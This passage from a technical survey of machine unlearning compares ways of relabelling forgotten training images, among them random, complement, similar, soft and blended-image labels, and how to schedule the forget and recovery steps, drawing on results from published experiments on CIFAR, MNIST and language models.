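|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One whole digit | 5.33% | 6.53% | 5.39% | 0.1027 | 0.1037 | 0.0001 |
| 200 images of one digit | 87.6% | 88.2% | 87.3% | 0.0554 | 0.0566 | 0.0001 |
| 200 random images | 93.9% | 94.2% | 93.9% | 0.0485 | 0.0501 | 0.0002 |

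Flipping looks nearly perfect when judged by forget accuracy, but in all three cases the flipped model's weights were slightly farther from the retrained model's weights than the untouched model's were. These increases are smaller than the variation between the five runs, so it is safer to conclude that flipping did not bring the weights closer, rather than that it moved them farther away.

The good forget accuracy also means little, because Yang and colleagues used it to decide when to stop the flipped runs and left out runs that failed to unlearn. After the removal of 200 random images, the flipped model classified only 84.8% of the test images correctly, compared with 92.6% for the retrained model and 92.7% for the model with computed labels.

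Flipping the labels didn't help when a whole digit was removed, although the theorem suggests it should have. The retrained model gives almost 95% of the removed images the other label, so $q$ is mostly negative. But the theorem applies to training that continues until the model fits every new label, and these runs stopped sooner. The experiment therefore supports the claim that computed labels are exact, but it doesn't test the overshoot formula.

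### What is lost when the features change

In a neural network, training changes the features as well as the last layer. Yang and colleagues extend their method by treating the last layer as $w$ and everything before it as the function $z$. They compute labels from the current features, train for a while, and then recompute the labels. To save computation, they usually estimate $\Pi_r$ from a fifth of the data.

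The computed label is then no longer the retrained network's prediction, because the retrained network would have learned different features. At best it is the prediction of a new last layer on old features that the forget set helped shape. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that an exactness guarantee covers a weight only if its inputs never depended on the data or can be deleted too. Their hand-designed image filters meet this condition, but the resulting model reached only 49% accuracy on CIFAR-10. A model using features from a public pretrained network reached 98%, but the guarantee does not cover what that network learned from its own training data.

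The last layer of a typical image classifier isn't over-parameterised either. In ResNet-18 it receives 512 features per image, while the retain set has tens of thousands of images. If the features of those images span all 512 dimensions, $\Pi_r$ leaves every vector unchanged, and Corollary 5 gives the original network's prediction.

The leverage formula also suggests that if a network has memorised a photograph, it probably did so mostly in the earlier layers, which the theorem does not cover. Leverages in a linear regression add up to the number of weights, so with 512 features and 50,000 images they average about 0.01. Removing one image would typically shift the last layer's prediction for that image by about 1% of the error.

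The results for networks were therefore mixed. The attack score in the table comes from a membership inference attack, and the aim is to match the retrained network's score.

| ResNet-18 | Retrained | Random relabelling | Computed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rockets removed from a broad class: attack score | 21.4% | 0.0% | 20.8% |
| Random 10% of CIFAR-100 removed: attack score | 54.6% | 4.0% | 18.3% |
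| Random 10% of CIFAR-100 removed: test accuracy | 75.4% | 72.7% | 70.0% |

Computed labels worked much better than random labels when the request was to remove part of a class. When the request was to remove random examples, computed labels came somewhat closer on the attack but were still far off, and they reduced test accuracy more.

Suppose an owner could use the retrained network's exact predictions as labels. At the retrained weights, the gradient $p-q$ on each forgotten example would then be zero, where $q$ is now the vector of target probabilities, so training on those examples would leave the weights unchanged. But many other weights produce the same outputs, and fine-tuning from the original network may end at any of them.

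Georgiev and colleagues tried this approach by fine-tuning networks towards the retrained network's outputs, and then towards estimates of those outputs from a statistical model of how predictions depend on the training set. The estimates worked nearly as well as the real outputs, and both came closer to retraining than earlier methods did. However, they measured success only by the networks' outputs.

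Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, found that matching outputs was not enough to remove the influence of training data. They trained a small language model that had learned English and Korean until its outputs almost exactly matched those of an English-only model. When they then trained both models on Korean, the one that had learned it before learned it much faster. A randomly initialised network trained to produce the same outputs was about as slow as the English-only model, so the difference came from the starting weights. This experiment removed a whole language, and the effect could be smaller for a few photographs.

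### Memorisation and difficulty

The overshoot formula implies that relabelling should work well on memorised examples and badly on the rest. *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues, 2024) provides data to check this. It measures how memorised an example is by taking the probability that a network classifies the example correctly after training with it and subtracting the probability after training without it.

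If the original model always gets the example right, the overshoot factor $2/(1-q)$ equals one divided by the memorisation score. Here $q$ is the average vote of many retrained models, counting +1 for the original label and −1 for the other. Flipping the label would overshoot tenfold on an example with a score of 0.1 and would be exact on one with a score of 1.

Zhao and colleagues built three forget sets of 3,000 images each: those with the lowest scores, those with scores nearest to 0.5, and those with the highest scores. Their overall score combines how closely the unlearned network's accuracy matches the retrained network's on the forget, retain and test sets, with 1 meaning a perfect match.

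| Forget set | Forget accuracy: retrained | Forget accuracy: random relabelling | Overall score: original model | Overall score: random relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, low memorisation | 99.7% | 86.7% | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| CIFAR-10, medium | 73.6% | 36.2% | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| CIFAR-10, high | 23.4% | 22.7% | 0.23 | 0.88 |
| CIFAR-100, low memorisation | 99.9% | 98.1% | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| CIFAR-100, medium | 52.6% | 68.0% | 0.52 | 0.55 |
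| CIFAR-100, high | 2.6% | 39.8% | 0.03 | 0.41 |

On CIFAR-10, the results for the least and most memorised images fit the prediction. Images with low memorisation scores needed no unlearning, and relabelling them only did damage. On highly memorised images, relabelling matched the retrained network's forget accuracy to within one percentage point, whereas most other methods did worse as memorisation increased.

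The medium set is an exception, since relabelling did worst there. One possible reason is that the least memorised images resemble many retained images, whose correct labels keep the model predicting the original answer. Images in the medium set resemble fewer retained images, so wrong labels can change the model's predictions for them more.

On CIFAR-100 the prediction fails. After relabelling, the network forgot too little of the highly memorised set, and its accuracy on the retain set fell to 79%. It still gave 40% of the images their original labels, so it was far from fitting the new ones, and a formula for fully converged training doesn't describe it. Anyone using memorisation to predict when relabelling will work therefore has reason to be cautious about the CIFAR-10 result.

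The good result on CIFAR-10 is for accuracy and does not extend to individual predictions. After unlearning the highly memorised set, the relabelled network's predictions differed from the retrained network's on 12.9% of images, compared with 7.3% for the original network before unlearning. Much of the disagreement probably comes from worse predictions on other images, as the relabelled network's accuracy on the retain set had fallen to 95%.

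Zhao and colleagues used these differences to treat a mixed CIFAR-10 forget set in parts. They left the least memorised third alone, fine-tuned on retained data to forget the middle third, and treated the most memorised third with a form of relabelling that changes only selected weights. This scored 0.97, while the best of the four methods they applied to the whole set at once scored 0.85. Memorisation scores take a great deal of computation, but the network's average confidence in each label during training is a reasonable substitute.

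### When the order of training matters

The exact-label theorem assumes a single training run from known initial weights. Large models often go through several stages of training on different data, and the order of the stages affects the final weights. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, asked whether unlearning can match retraining in this setting. They consider "local" methods, which use only gradients computed on the forget set, and assume these methods do not use information about the training order.

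Their proof concerns over-parameterised linear regression. Two models learn the same two datasets in opposite orders, and the operator then applies gradient ascent to both with the same forget set. If their weights differ by $\Delta_0$ at the start, then after $t$ steps they differ by

$$\Delta_t=(I+M)^t\,\Delta_0,\qquad M=\tfrac{2\eta}{k}X_U^\top X_U$$

where the rows of $X_U$ are the features of the $k$ forgotten examples. Any difference along those features grows exponentially, and the two models' predictions on test data move apart with it. After enough steps, at most one of the models can be close to the retrained one.

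Yu and colleagues do not analyse relabelling, but the same calculation applies with the sign reversed. Training on new labels gives $\Delta_t=(I-M)^t\Delta_0$. With a small enough learning rate, differences between the two models along the forgotten examples' features shrink to zero, and all other differences remain unchanged. Relabelling on the forget set alone therefore avoids the exponential divergence, but it can't bring both models to the retrained weights.

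When the retain set is added, however, both models end at the same weights if they started from zero and then train until they fit the whole relabelled dataset exactly, because the data determine the weights in every direction in which the models could differ. With the exact labels, these are the weights that retraining from zero on the retain set would give. In a linear model, the recovery step can therefore help remove the examples' influence as well as repair accuracy, but there is no comparable guarantee for networks.

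Yu and colleagues also tested language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They put each model through the same four training stages in different orders, changing the position of the forget set each time. They then applied gradient ascent and two related methods, but not relabelling. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, ascent lowered the average log-probability of the unwanted responses by 14.9 if the model had learned them in the first stage and by 2.9 if it had learned them in the last. The effect of unlearning on accuracy in mathematics problems varied by more than 20 percentage points across the different orders.

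The result rules out a general guarantee for local methods that ignore the training history, though such a method may still match retraining for a particular model. The proof does not cover methods that use the retain set, as label inversion does in its recovery step, or methods that the owner prepared for during the original training.

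## Choosing the new labels

The exact label for a forgotten example is the answer a retrained network would give. An owner who can't retrain has to guess that answer, and the usual rules for choosing labels differ mainly in how accurate the guess is. *Towards Natural Machine Unlearning* measures the conflict between a new label and the retrained network's prediction by the KL divergence between them. If the new label is a single class $k$, this is $-\log p_k$, where $p_k$ is the probability the retrained network gives to that class.

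Suppose the retrained network would give a forgotten photograph of a cat a probability of 0.80 for "cat", 0.12 for "dog" and 0.01 for each of the other eight CIFAR-10 classes.

| New label | Divergence from the retrained network's prediction |
|---|---|
| "Frog", the complement of "cat" | 4.61 |
| A random wrong class, on average | 4.33 |
| An equal share for each wrong class | 2.13 |
| "Dog", the nearest wrong class | 2.12 |
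| An equal share for all ten classes | 1.62 |
| "Cat", the original label | 0.22 |

The original label conflicts least because this photograph needs almost no unlearning, but training on that label would leave the network as overconfident as before. If the retrained network had instead given "dog" a probability of 0.80 and the original label 0.12, "dog" would conflict least. The measure is useful for comparing wrong labels, but an owner can't compute it without the retrained network.

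### A fixed complement

Hatua and colleagues inverted labels by subtracting the class number from 9. The CIFAR-10 classes run alphabetically from 0 (aeroplane) to 9 (truck), so aeroplanes and trucks swap labels, as do automobiles and ships, birds and horses, cats and frogs, and deer and dogs. The rule gives the same labels on every run and guarantees a wrong label if the number of classes is even. With an odd number, the middle class maps to itself, so in Food-101N, with classes numbered 0 to 100, class 50 would keep its label.

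Every swap stays within the vehicles or within the animals, but only because of how the class names happen to fall in alphabetical order. The pairing is otherwise unrelated to how the images look. For example, cats are relabeled as frogs and dogs as deer, although cats and dogs look more like each other.

Applying the rule twice restores the original label, so anyone who knows the rule can recover the true label from the wrong one. If the network confidently labels a forget-set photograph "frog", its original label was "cat". The rule also helps an outsider work out which photographs were in the forget set. An ordinary mistake would more likely be to label a cat "dog", so a confident "frog" suggests deliberate relabelling.

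Giving all the forgotten cats the same new label also makes mistakes on retained cats more likely. A random forget set of 5,000 images contains about 500 cats, and training on them teaches the model to associate the features that cats share with "frog". Random wrong labels lower the "cat" logit just as fast, but they spread the corresponding rise over nine classes. Complement labels therefore raise the "frog" logit about nine times as fast as random labels do. In Hatua and colleagues' experiment, complement labels did no better against a membership inference attack than plain fine-tuning, so the main argument for them is convenience.

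### Random wrong labels

A random wrong label avoids the fixed pairing and doesn't reveal the original class. The operator can draw it once per image or again at every epoch. The choice makes little difference over a few epochs.

In longer runs, the loss on the forget set can fall towards zero if each image keeps one label. With fresh labels over ten classes, the expected loss cannot fall below $\log 9\approx 2.2$, so the observed loss should level off near that value.

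In 2024, Di and colleagues compared random relabelling with retraining on several tasks. They used ResNet-18 for images and the language model BERT for 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online posts sorted by topic. The attack columns show the percentage of forgotten examples that a membership inference attack classified as outside the training data.

| Removed | Forget accuracy: retrained | Forget accuracy: random labels | Attack: retrained | Attack: random labels |
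|---|---|---|---|---|
| One class of CIFAR-10 | 0% | 0.01% | 100% | 100% |
| Random 10% of CIFAR-10 | 91.9% | 97.2% | 17.4% | 18.6% |
| Random 10% of CIFAR-100 | 70.5% | 95.9% | 53.5% | 50.1% |
| Random 10% of 20 Newsgroups | 92.6% | 62.8% | 9.3% | 37.2% |
| One of five subclasses in a broad CIFAR-100 class | 86.7% | 43.1% | 28.5% | 98.6% |

The same rule produced far too little forgetting on CIFAR-100 and far too much on the text and subclass tasks, so the fine-tuning settings evidently matter as much as the label. Di and colleagues also tuned random relabelling to match retraining. This worked well on CIFAR-10, with a forget accuracy of 91.2% and an attack result of 17.6%. On CIFAR-100, forget accuracy dropped to 59.9%, well below the target, and the attack classified 93% of the forgotten images as not being in the training set.

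Whole classes are the easiest case to unlearn, since any wrong label moves forget accuracy towards the correct value of zero. Random labels can still lower test accuracy on a larger dataset. When Di and colleagues removed one class from ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in a thousand classes, test accuracy was 62.9% after random relabelling and 69.6% after retraining.

### The nearest wrong class

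If a network retrained without a particular cat image misclassifies that image, it probably labels it a dog. This is a reason to relabel each image to be forgotten with the wrong class that the original network scores highest. Boundary Shrink, an early method of this kind, uses the nearest wrong class, the one just across the network's decision boundary.

Boundary Shrink did badly in Di and colleagues' tests. When used to remove one CIFAR-100 class, it left test accuracy at 50.0%, compared with 77.3% for random labels and 71.1% for retraining. When the forget set was a random tenth of CIFAR-100, it had almost no effect, as the network still classified 97.8% of that set correctly. However, these figures compare whole methods, and Boundary Shrink differs from the random-label method in more than its labels.

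A newer version comes from Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Machine Unlearning for Quantized Neural Networks via Adaptive Gradient Reweighting*. They worked with quantised networks, which store each weight in a few bits so that they can run on small devices. Their "similar label" is the wrong class whose predicted probability is closest to that of the original class $y$:

$$k_{\text{new}}=\arg\min_{k\neq y}\,|p_k-p_y|$$

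The method picks the label whose probability is closest to that of the original label. While the network is still confident in the original label, this is the second most probable label. But the method recalculates the labels at every epoch, and the choice changes as forgetting proceeds. Suppose the network now gives an image of a cat probabilities of 0.85 for "dog", 0.06 for "frog" and 0.05 for "cat". The next label is then "frog", because its probability is closest to that of "cat". This may help by keeping the network from growing ever more confident in "dog", but "frog" is not similar to "cat" in any ordinary sense.

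Tong and colleagues justify the rule by arguing that similar probabilities give similar gradients, so training on the new label moves the weights in nearly the same direction as training on the original one. The gradient formula $g=p-e_y$ contradicts this. If two classes each have a probability of 0.5, the gradients for their labels are $(-0.5,\,0.5)$ and $(0.5,\,-0.5)$, which are opposite. If the gradients were similar, training on the new label would strengthen the original answer. The likely behaviour of the retrained network is a better reason for choosing the runner-up.

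The method also reweights the losses so that forgotten and retained images contribute more equally to each update. Tong and colleagues tested it with and without each component on a four-bit ResNet-18, with a random 10% of CIFAR-100 as the forget set. The first two methods in the table use no reweighting. The attack column gives the share of forgotten images that the attack classified as outside the training set, and the last column gives the average difference from retraining over the four measures.

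| Method | Forget accuracy | Retain accuracy | Test accuracy | Attack | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 74.8% | 100.0% | 72.4% | 56.4% | 0 |
| Random labels | 68.5% | 98.9% | 69.5% | 85.6% | 9.9 |
| Similar labels | 69.8% | 92.1% | 68.6% | 58.0% | 4.6 |
| Random labels, reweighted | 73.7% | 96.5% | 65.9% | 51.1% | 4.1 |
| Similar labels, reweighted | 75.7% | 97.9% | 67.3% | 52.1% | 3.1 |

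With reweighting, similar labels reduced the average gap by only one point, mostly through better accuracy on the retain and test sets. Without reweighting, they reduced the gap by more than five points, nearly all from the attack result, while retain accuracy fell by seven points. The random-label figures without reweighting come from the main comparison and may reflect different settings. Similar labels seem to help, but reweighting the two kinds of image helped about as much.

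Random labels were already adequate on CIFAR-10, the easier dataset, where their average gap was 1.05 points in an ordinary ResNet-18 and 1.92 points in the quantised one.

### Soft targets

A soft target assigns probability to several classes. Unlike a single label, it can represent uncertainty and leave some of the probability on the original class.

Li and Ghosh (2023), in *Random Relabeling for Efficient Machine Unlearning*, train each forgotten example on all its wrong labels in a single batch. The gradients for the $K-1$ wrong labels add up to $(K-1)(p-q)$, where $q$ assigns equal probability to every wrong class. Training on fresh random labels pushes the model in the same direction on average, but with noise. After they removed 600 handwritten digits from a small MNIST network one at a time, its test accuracy was 97.0%, compared with 99.1% for a retrained network. The unlearned network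 still recognised 97.7% of the removed digits, and the retrained one recognised 99.0%.

Li and Ghosh call the effectiveness of this procedure "self-explanatory" because the wrong labels counter the original one, but they did not test whether the removed examples still influenced the network. Their accuracy figures don't show this either, since a network that had forgotten nothing would also recognise about 99% of the digits. Accuracy depended heavily on the optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes. With Adam, it fell to the level of guessing at every learning rate they tried. With AdaDelta, it did not fall at all over 400 removals, but this may be because the network changed very little.

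Label smoothing is another way to make a soft target. For a smoothing rate $\alpha$ it replaces the one-hot label $e_y$ with

$$t=(1-\alpha)\,e_y+\frac{\alpha}{K}\mathbf{1}$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. A positive $\alpha$ moves some probability from the labelled class to the others, which is common in ordinary training. Di and colleagues combine a negative $\alpha$ with gradient ascent. This raises the loss on the original label and lowers it on every wrong one, so the method is partly relabelling and partly ascent.

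In the three-class example with $p=(0.98,\,0.01,\,0.01)$, $\alpha=-0.3$ gives $t=(1.2,\,-0.1,\,-0.1)$. Ascent moves the logits along $p-t=(-0.22,\,0.11,\,0.11)$, a step eleven times as long as plain ascent's. Smoothing thus keeps ascent from starting too slowly on memorised examples, but it doesn't supply a stopping point, because $p_1-1.2$ stays negative however far $p_1$ falls.

Di and colleagues choose $\alpha$ separately for each forgotten image, according to how many retained images in the batch lie close to it. They want weaker smoothing for images with many close neighbours, because a retrained network would still recognise them. Their printed formula does the reverse, since it makes $\alpha$ proportional to the number of neighbours.

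Di and colleagues also tested the effect of smoothing separately. On a random 10% of CIFAR-10, ascent combined with retain-set training lowered forget accuracy to 85.9%, below the retrained network's 91.9%. Adding smoothing lowered it to 74.9% and reduced test accuracy from 90.2% to 84.8%. The goal in these runs was to forget as much as possible. When they tuned the full method to match retraining, it came closer to retraining than tuned random relabelling did on CIFAR-100, with a forget accuracy of 78.3% and an attack result of 49.5%. On CIFAR-10, tuned random relabelling came closer on both measures.

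### The output of an untrained network

The Bad Teacher method passes each forgotten image through an untrained network with random weights, then trains the original network to reproduce that output as a soft target. For retained images, the target is the original network's own output. The untrained network has learned nothing about the forgotten images, so its output can't pass on anything the original network learned about them.

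However, an untrained network gives every class a similar probability, which a retrained network does for very few images. *Towards Natural Machine Unlearning* tested this target in 2024. When the forget set was scattered across the classes, most predictions ended up between the original prediction and equal probabilities for every class. The original label often still had the highest probability, but with much lower confidence, so forget accuracy stayed close to the retrained network's. But the unusually low confidence made the images stand out. On a random 1% of CIFAR-100, the attack classified 98% of them as absent from the training data, compared with 45% for the retrained network.

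The same mechanism is a problem when forgetting a whole class, because the network should then stop predicting the original label. After Bad Teacher was used to remove the CIFAR-100 class "sea", the network still correctly classified 16% of the forgotten images and 26% of the test images from that class.

The method preserves accuracy on other images fairly well. When the forget set was a random 10% of CIFAR-100, test accuracy was 74.3%, compared with 72.6% for random labels and 75.7% for retraining. *Towards Natural Machine Unlearning* attributes the preserved accuracy to the soft targets on the retained images. An operator could also combine these targets with a different rule for the forget set.

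### Retained labels on blended images

Under all the rules so far, the network learns something false about an unaltered image. *Towards Natural Machine Unlearning* proposes a method, NatMU, that changes the image as well. For each forgotten image, NatMU finds the four wrong classes to which the original network assigns the highest probabilities, and picks one random retained image from each. It blends the forgotten image with each of these four images and gives every blend the retained image's label. A blend of a forgotten cat image and a retained dog image has the label "dog", which is correct for part of the picture.

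The blending weights vary across the image. In the first blend, the forgotten image is strongest in the middle and fades out towards the left and right edges. The second reverses this pattern, and the other two are the first two rotated by 90 degrees. A single setting shifts the overall balance between the two images. A forget set of 5,000 images produces 20,000 blends, so with a retain set of 45,000, each epoch covers 65,000 images instead of 50,000.

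The idea is that the network can get the label right by using the retained image, which it can already classify, without using the forgotten one. Under Yang and colleagues' theorem for linear models, however, a model that fits blends made in feature space must also learn to give the forgotten image the retained label. Real networks seem to behave differently when trained briefly on blended pixels. The network rarely gave the new label to the forgotten part alone when the retained content was present, but quickly learned to do so when that content was absent.

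Removing one component of NatMU at a time shows how much the blending contributes. On a random 1% of CIFAR-100, forget accuracy was 75.3% for the retrained network and 75.1% for NatMU. It dropped to 58.0% when the same faded versions of the forgotten images were used with nothing mixed in, and to 1.2% when the whole forgotten image was used under each of the four wrong labels. The paper calls the last version random labelling, but by NatMU's selection rule its labels are the original network's four most likely wrong classes. Plausible wrong labels alone therefore did not prevent over-forgetting. The label rule doesn't explain the whole drop, because a tuned run with one random label per image ended at 75.7%.

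The main advantage of blending is that the result depends less on the settings. The next table uses the same 500 CIFAR-100 images and a ResNet-18. The "transferred" column shows results with settings tuned for a forget set ten times as large. The attack column gives the share of images in the tuned run that the attack classified as not in the training set.

| Target for the forget set | Forget accuracy: tuned, 5 epochs | Forget accuracy: 20 epochs | Forget accuracy: transferred | Attack |
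|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random wrong label | 75.7% | 0.0% | 29.0% | 93% |
| Untrained network's output | 74.2% | 50.2% | 39.7% | 98% |
| Retained label on a blend | 75.1% | 71.6% | 73.8% | 58% |
| Retrained network | 75.3% | 75.3% | 75.3% | 45% |

All three targets work when the operator can tune them against a retrained network, but an operator who has that network doesn't need unlearning. Without a retrained network to compare against, an operator using random labels could easily stop at the wrong point. The attack result for blends was also much closer to the retrained network's, though it still differed by 13 points.

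NatMU was similarly stable when removing part of a class. The retrained network recognised 3% of the forgotten rockets, 46% of the images in another group of vehicles and 80% of the sea pictures. After 20 epochs, NatMU reached 4%, 44% and 80%, while random labels reached 0% for all three.

NatMU still has weaknesses. After 20 epochs on a random 10% of CIFAR-100, forget accuracy had fallen to 68%, against 75% for retraining. Settings tuned for rockets gave 74% when reused on sea pictures, six points below the target. NatMU also needs the whole retain set and hand-designed blending patterns.

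### When the original label was wrong

Sometimes the images in the forget set were mislabelled from the start, so changing a label may correct it. A network retrained on clean data would usually classify a mislabelled image of a cat as "cat", so the true label is close to the output that exact unlearning would produce. With two classes, flipping a wrong label always corrects it. With ten classes, a label drawn at random from all ten is correct one time in ten, repeats the old error one time in ten, and otherwise introduces a new error.

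Correcting the labels makes sense when an audit has found the errors and the owner is allowed to keep the images. It does not fulfill a person's withdrawal of permission, because the network still learns from that person's image.

In August 2026, de Santana and Cordeiro compared five ways of repairing networks trained on mislabelled data: gradient ascent, fine-tuning on the retain set, random relabelling, and the more elaborate SalUn and MUNBa. They ran each for ten epochs on a ResNet-18, keeping the settings the same within each dataset. The table gives test accuracy for the two simplest methods that worked on most kinds of error. The figures are averages of three runs, except for Food-101N, which had one.

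| Errors in the training data | Fine-tuning on the retain set | Random relabelling |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 20% random errors | 67.0% | 68.3% |
| CIFAR-100, 50% random errors | 61.6% | 62.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 80% random errors | 36.5% | 32.1% |
| CIFAR-100, 30% errors that depend on the image | 61.4% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 40% confusions between similar classes | 92.8% | 92.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 30% foreign images | 93.3% | 90.5% |
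| Food-101N, about 20% real errors | 72.8% | 73.1% |

Random relabelling helped most when the errors depended on what was in the image. De Santana and Cordeiro suggest that such errors become part of what the network has learned about the classes, and that new labels disrupt them more effectively than fine-tuning does. On Food-101N, random relabelling had the highest accuracy of the five methods, but a lead of 0.3 points in a single run is weak evidence that it is better. It did worse than fine-tuning when 80% of the labels were wrong, perhaps because the randomly relabelled images then far outnumbered the correctly labelled ones. It also did worse with foreign images, the case in which retraining itself lowers accuracy.

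None of the five methods used the correct labels, so the comparison doesn't show how much correcting the labels would improve the results. De Santana and Cordeiro also assumed that the audit had flagged only mislabelled images, but real audits sometimes flag correctly labelled ones too.

Cha, Cho and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Unlearn*, did test correction, in the harder case where the owner no longer has the retain set. They choose a new label for each image and train the network until it predicts that label. To limit the damage, they also alter copies of each image slightly so that the original network assigns them to other classes, and train on those copies with the labels it gave them. The copies stand in for the retain set because they indicate where the original boundaries between classes were.

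They applied this to photographs from ImageNet-A, a collection of natural images that strong classifiers confidently get wrong. With 64 photographs, plain fine-tuning on the correct labels fixed every answer but lowered ImageNet test accuracy from 76.2% to 69.9%. Adding the altered copies fixed 95% of the answers and kept test accuracy at 72.7%. With 16 photographs, plain fine-tuning reduced test accuracy less than adding the copies did. The photographs had not been in the training data, so this experiment measures how well relabelling can edit answers but not whether it can remove the influence of training examples.

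For actual deletion requests, Cha and colleagues reject the retrained model as a standard because, they argue, it can still reveal information about a deleted image by generalising from similar ones. They aim instead to have every forgotten image misclassified. This may suit an owner who wants to suppress particular answers, but for privacy it has the usual drawback of over-forgetting. They found no pattern in the wrong labels the network gave to 512 forgotten images, so the method at least avoids the complement rule's leak.

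### Matching the label to the task

These choices assume that the owner can't retrain and so can't tune the method against a retrained network.

| Task | Label to try first | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a whole class | A random wrong label | Check accuracy on the other classes, especially in large datasets |
| Remove part of a class | A retained label on a blended image | Settings may not carry over from one subclass to another |
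| Remove scattered examples | A retained label on a blended image | Membership attacks may still give a different result than after retraining |
| Remove scattered examples without blending | A similar label, recalculated at every epoch | Balance the forget and retain losses |
| Repair known label errors | The correct label | Unsuitable if the image itself must go |
| Repair errors whose correct labels are unknown | A random label, or fine-tuning on the retain set alone | Prefer fine-tuning if most labels are wrong |
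| Change a few answers without the retain set | An individually chosen label | Expect some loss of accuracy on other images |

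## Running the forget and recovery steps

After changing the labels, the operator must decide how long to train on each set, in what order, and at what learning rates. These decisions can matter as much as the labels. In Di and colleagues' tests, the same random-label rule produced far too little forgetting on one task and far too much on another.

### One epoch of the procedure

In its basic form, the procedure makes two passes in every epoch, one over the relabelled forget set and one over the retain set:

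```
model = copy of the original network
for each epoch:
    for each batch of images x in the forget set:    # forget step
        t = changed labels of x
        update model to lower loss(model(x), t)      # learning rate a
    for each batch of images x in the retain set:    # recovery step
        y = original labels of x
        update model to lower loss(model(x), y)      # learning rate b
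    save the weights and measure accuracy
    if the stopping rule is met: stop
```

Hatua and colleagues use the same two passes, but they describe neither a stopping rule nor separate learning rates.

With a batch size of 128, the 5,000 forgotten images make 40 batches and the 45,000 retained images make 352. An epoch therefore has 392 updates, about as many as an epoch of ordinary training on all 50,000 images. The recovery step accounts for 90% of these updates. Ten epochs take 3,920 updates, while retraining for 200 epochs on the retained images takes 70,400.

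Each image appears once per epoch, but both steps update the same weights, and the recovery step makes nearly nine times as many updates as the forget step. It can therefore undo much of the forgetting before the epoch ends. Its effect is weaker at first than this ratio suggests, because the retained images' gradients stay small until the forget step has done some damage.

An operator can change the balance through the batch sizes. Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023) did this for their method, SCRUB, in *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*. To remove selected examples from CIFAR-10, they used forget batches of 16 and retain batches of 64. To remove a whole class with a ResNet, they used forget batches of 512 and retain batches of 128. In the example above, forget batches of 16 would give 313 updates instead of 40.

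Another option is to shorten the recovery step. *Revisiting Machine Unlearning with Dimensional Alignment* (Seo, Kim and Han, 2024) uses only a random sample of the retain set, the same size as the forget set. That would cut the epoch to 80 updates, but it would mean using only a ninth of the retained images for recovery.

After 39 full batches, the last batch has only eight forgotten images. Most training code averages the loss over each batch, so each of those eight counts sixteen times as much as an image in a full batch. Reshuffling at every epoch stops the same images from always getting the extra weight.

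### Order and learning rates

The earlier three-class example shows how much the order can matter. It has a forgotten image and a retained neighbour, both of class 1, whose representations have an inner product of 0.8. The original network gives class 1 a probability of 0.98 for the forgotten image and 0.90 for the neighbour. Suppose the operator makes three updates that train the network to label the forgotten image as class 2 and three that train it to label the neighbour correctly.

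| Order of the six updates | Probability of class 1, forgotten image | Probability of class 1, retained neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Three recovery, then three forget | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| Alternating, starting with forget | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Three forget, then three recovery | 0.86 | 0.80 |

Recovery does little when it comes first because the network already classifies the neighbour correctly. The forget updates then damage that classification, and no later step repairs it. When recovery comes last, it has large errors to correct and undoes most of the damage to the neighbour, but it also restores the forgotten image's original label. Alternating the two steps gives results between these extremes. The exact results depend on the learning rate and on how similar the images are.

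Momentum and batch normalisation are two further reasons to finish with the retain set. Most optimisers use momentum, which adds a share of the earlier updates to each new one. If that share is 0.9, the tenth recovery update still includes about a third of the last forget gradient. ResNet-18 normally uses batch normalisation, which keeps running averages of the network's activations. A pass over images of a single class moves those averages towards that class, and a pass over the retain set moves them back. Seo and colleagues used a version of ResNet-18 with group normalisation, which keeps no such averages.

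*Synthetic Forgetting without Access* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on learning rates. They wanted to remove a class after its images had been deleted, using only a small sample of the retained data. They trained a generator to produce synthetic images that carry the forgotten class's label but don't resemble the class. Training on these images teaches the network to associate the label with irrelevant features. Label inversion instead keeps the image and changes the label.

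Their procedure has two phases. The erasing phase trains on the synthetic images and the retained sample together, at a high learning rate. The recovery phase trains on the retained sample alone, at a low rate. They also tried using the same rate for both phases. The table shows their results for removing one CIFAR-10 class with a tenth of the retained data.

| Learning rates | Forget accuracy | Retain accuracy |
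|---|---|---|
| High, then low | 0.0% | 87.5% |
| High in both phases | 0.0% | 58.7% |
| Low in both phases | 33.2% | 88.2% |

The low learning rate (0.0004) was too weak to erase the class, and the high rate (0.004) was too disruptive for recovery. Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, and CIFAR-100 showed the same pattern. For the combination that worked, the paper lists 0.004 for both phases, which must be a mistake because that would make it identical to the high-rate run.

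This supports using a larger learning rate for the forget step when the target is zero forget accuracy. When the examples to forget are scattered, the target is usually close to test accuracy, and a high learning rate can push forget accuracy below it within a few updates.

### What recovery brings back

Training on retained cats also raises the "cat" probability for the forgotten ones, as it did for the two images in the example. Much of this increase is correct, since a network retrained without the forgotten cats would still recognise most of them.

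However, recovery starts from representations that the forgotten photographs helped to shape. The network may still respond to a particular background that it memorised together with "cat" and now associates with "ship". As recovery weakens the association with "ship", the memorised "cat" label can return. Forget accuracy rises whether the cause is resemblance or memory, so it doesn't measure how much each contributes.

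Cats that the network never trained on are a useful comparison, because it can recognise them only by their resemblance to cats it did train on. If the network is more confident about the forgotten cats than about the unseen ones, it probably still retains some information from training on them. If it is less confident, the wrong labels are probably still having an effect. Equal confidence is encouraging but not conclusive, because these two effects can cancel out.

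When the forget set is a whole class, no retained image has its label. Each recovery update lowers the forgotten class's logit in proportion to the probability the network still gives it. Recovery therefore helps suppress the old answer, but it may not remove what the network learned about the class. Seo and colleagues fine-tuned only the last layer of a CIFAR-10 network on retained images. Accuracy on the forgotten class fell from 92.9% to 0%, but the representations did not change. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on frozen representations, still recognised 92.9% of the class's test images, compared with 65.4% for the retrained network.

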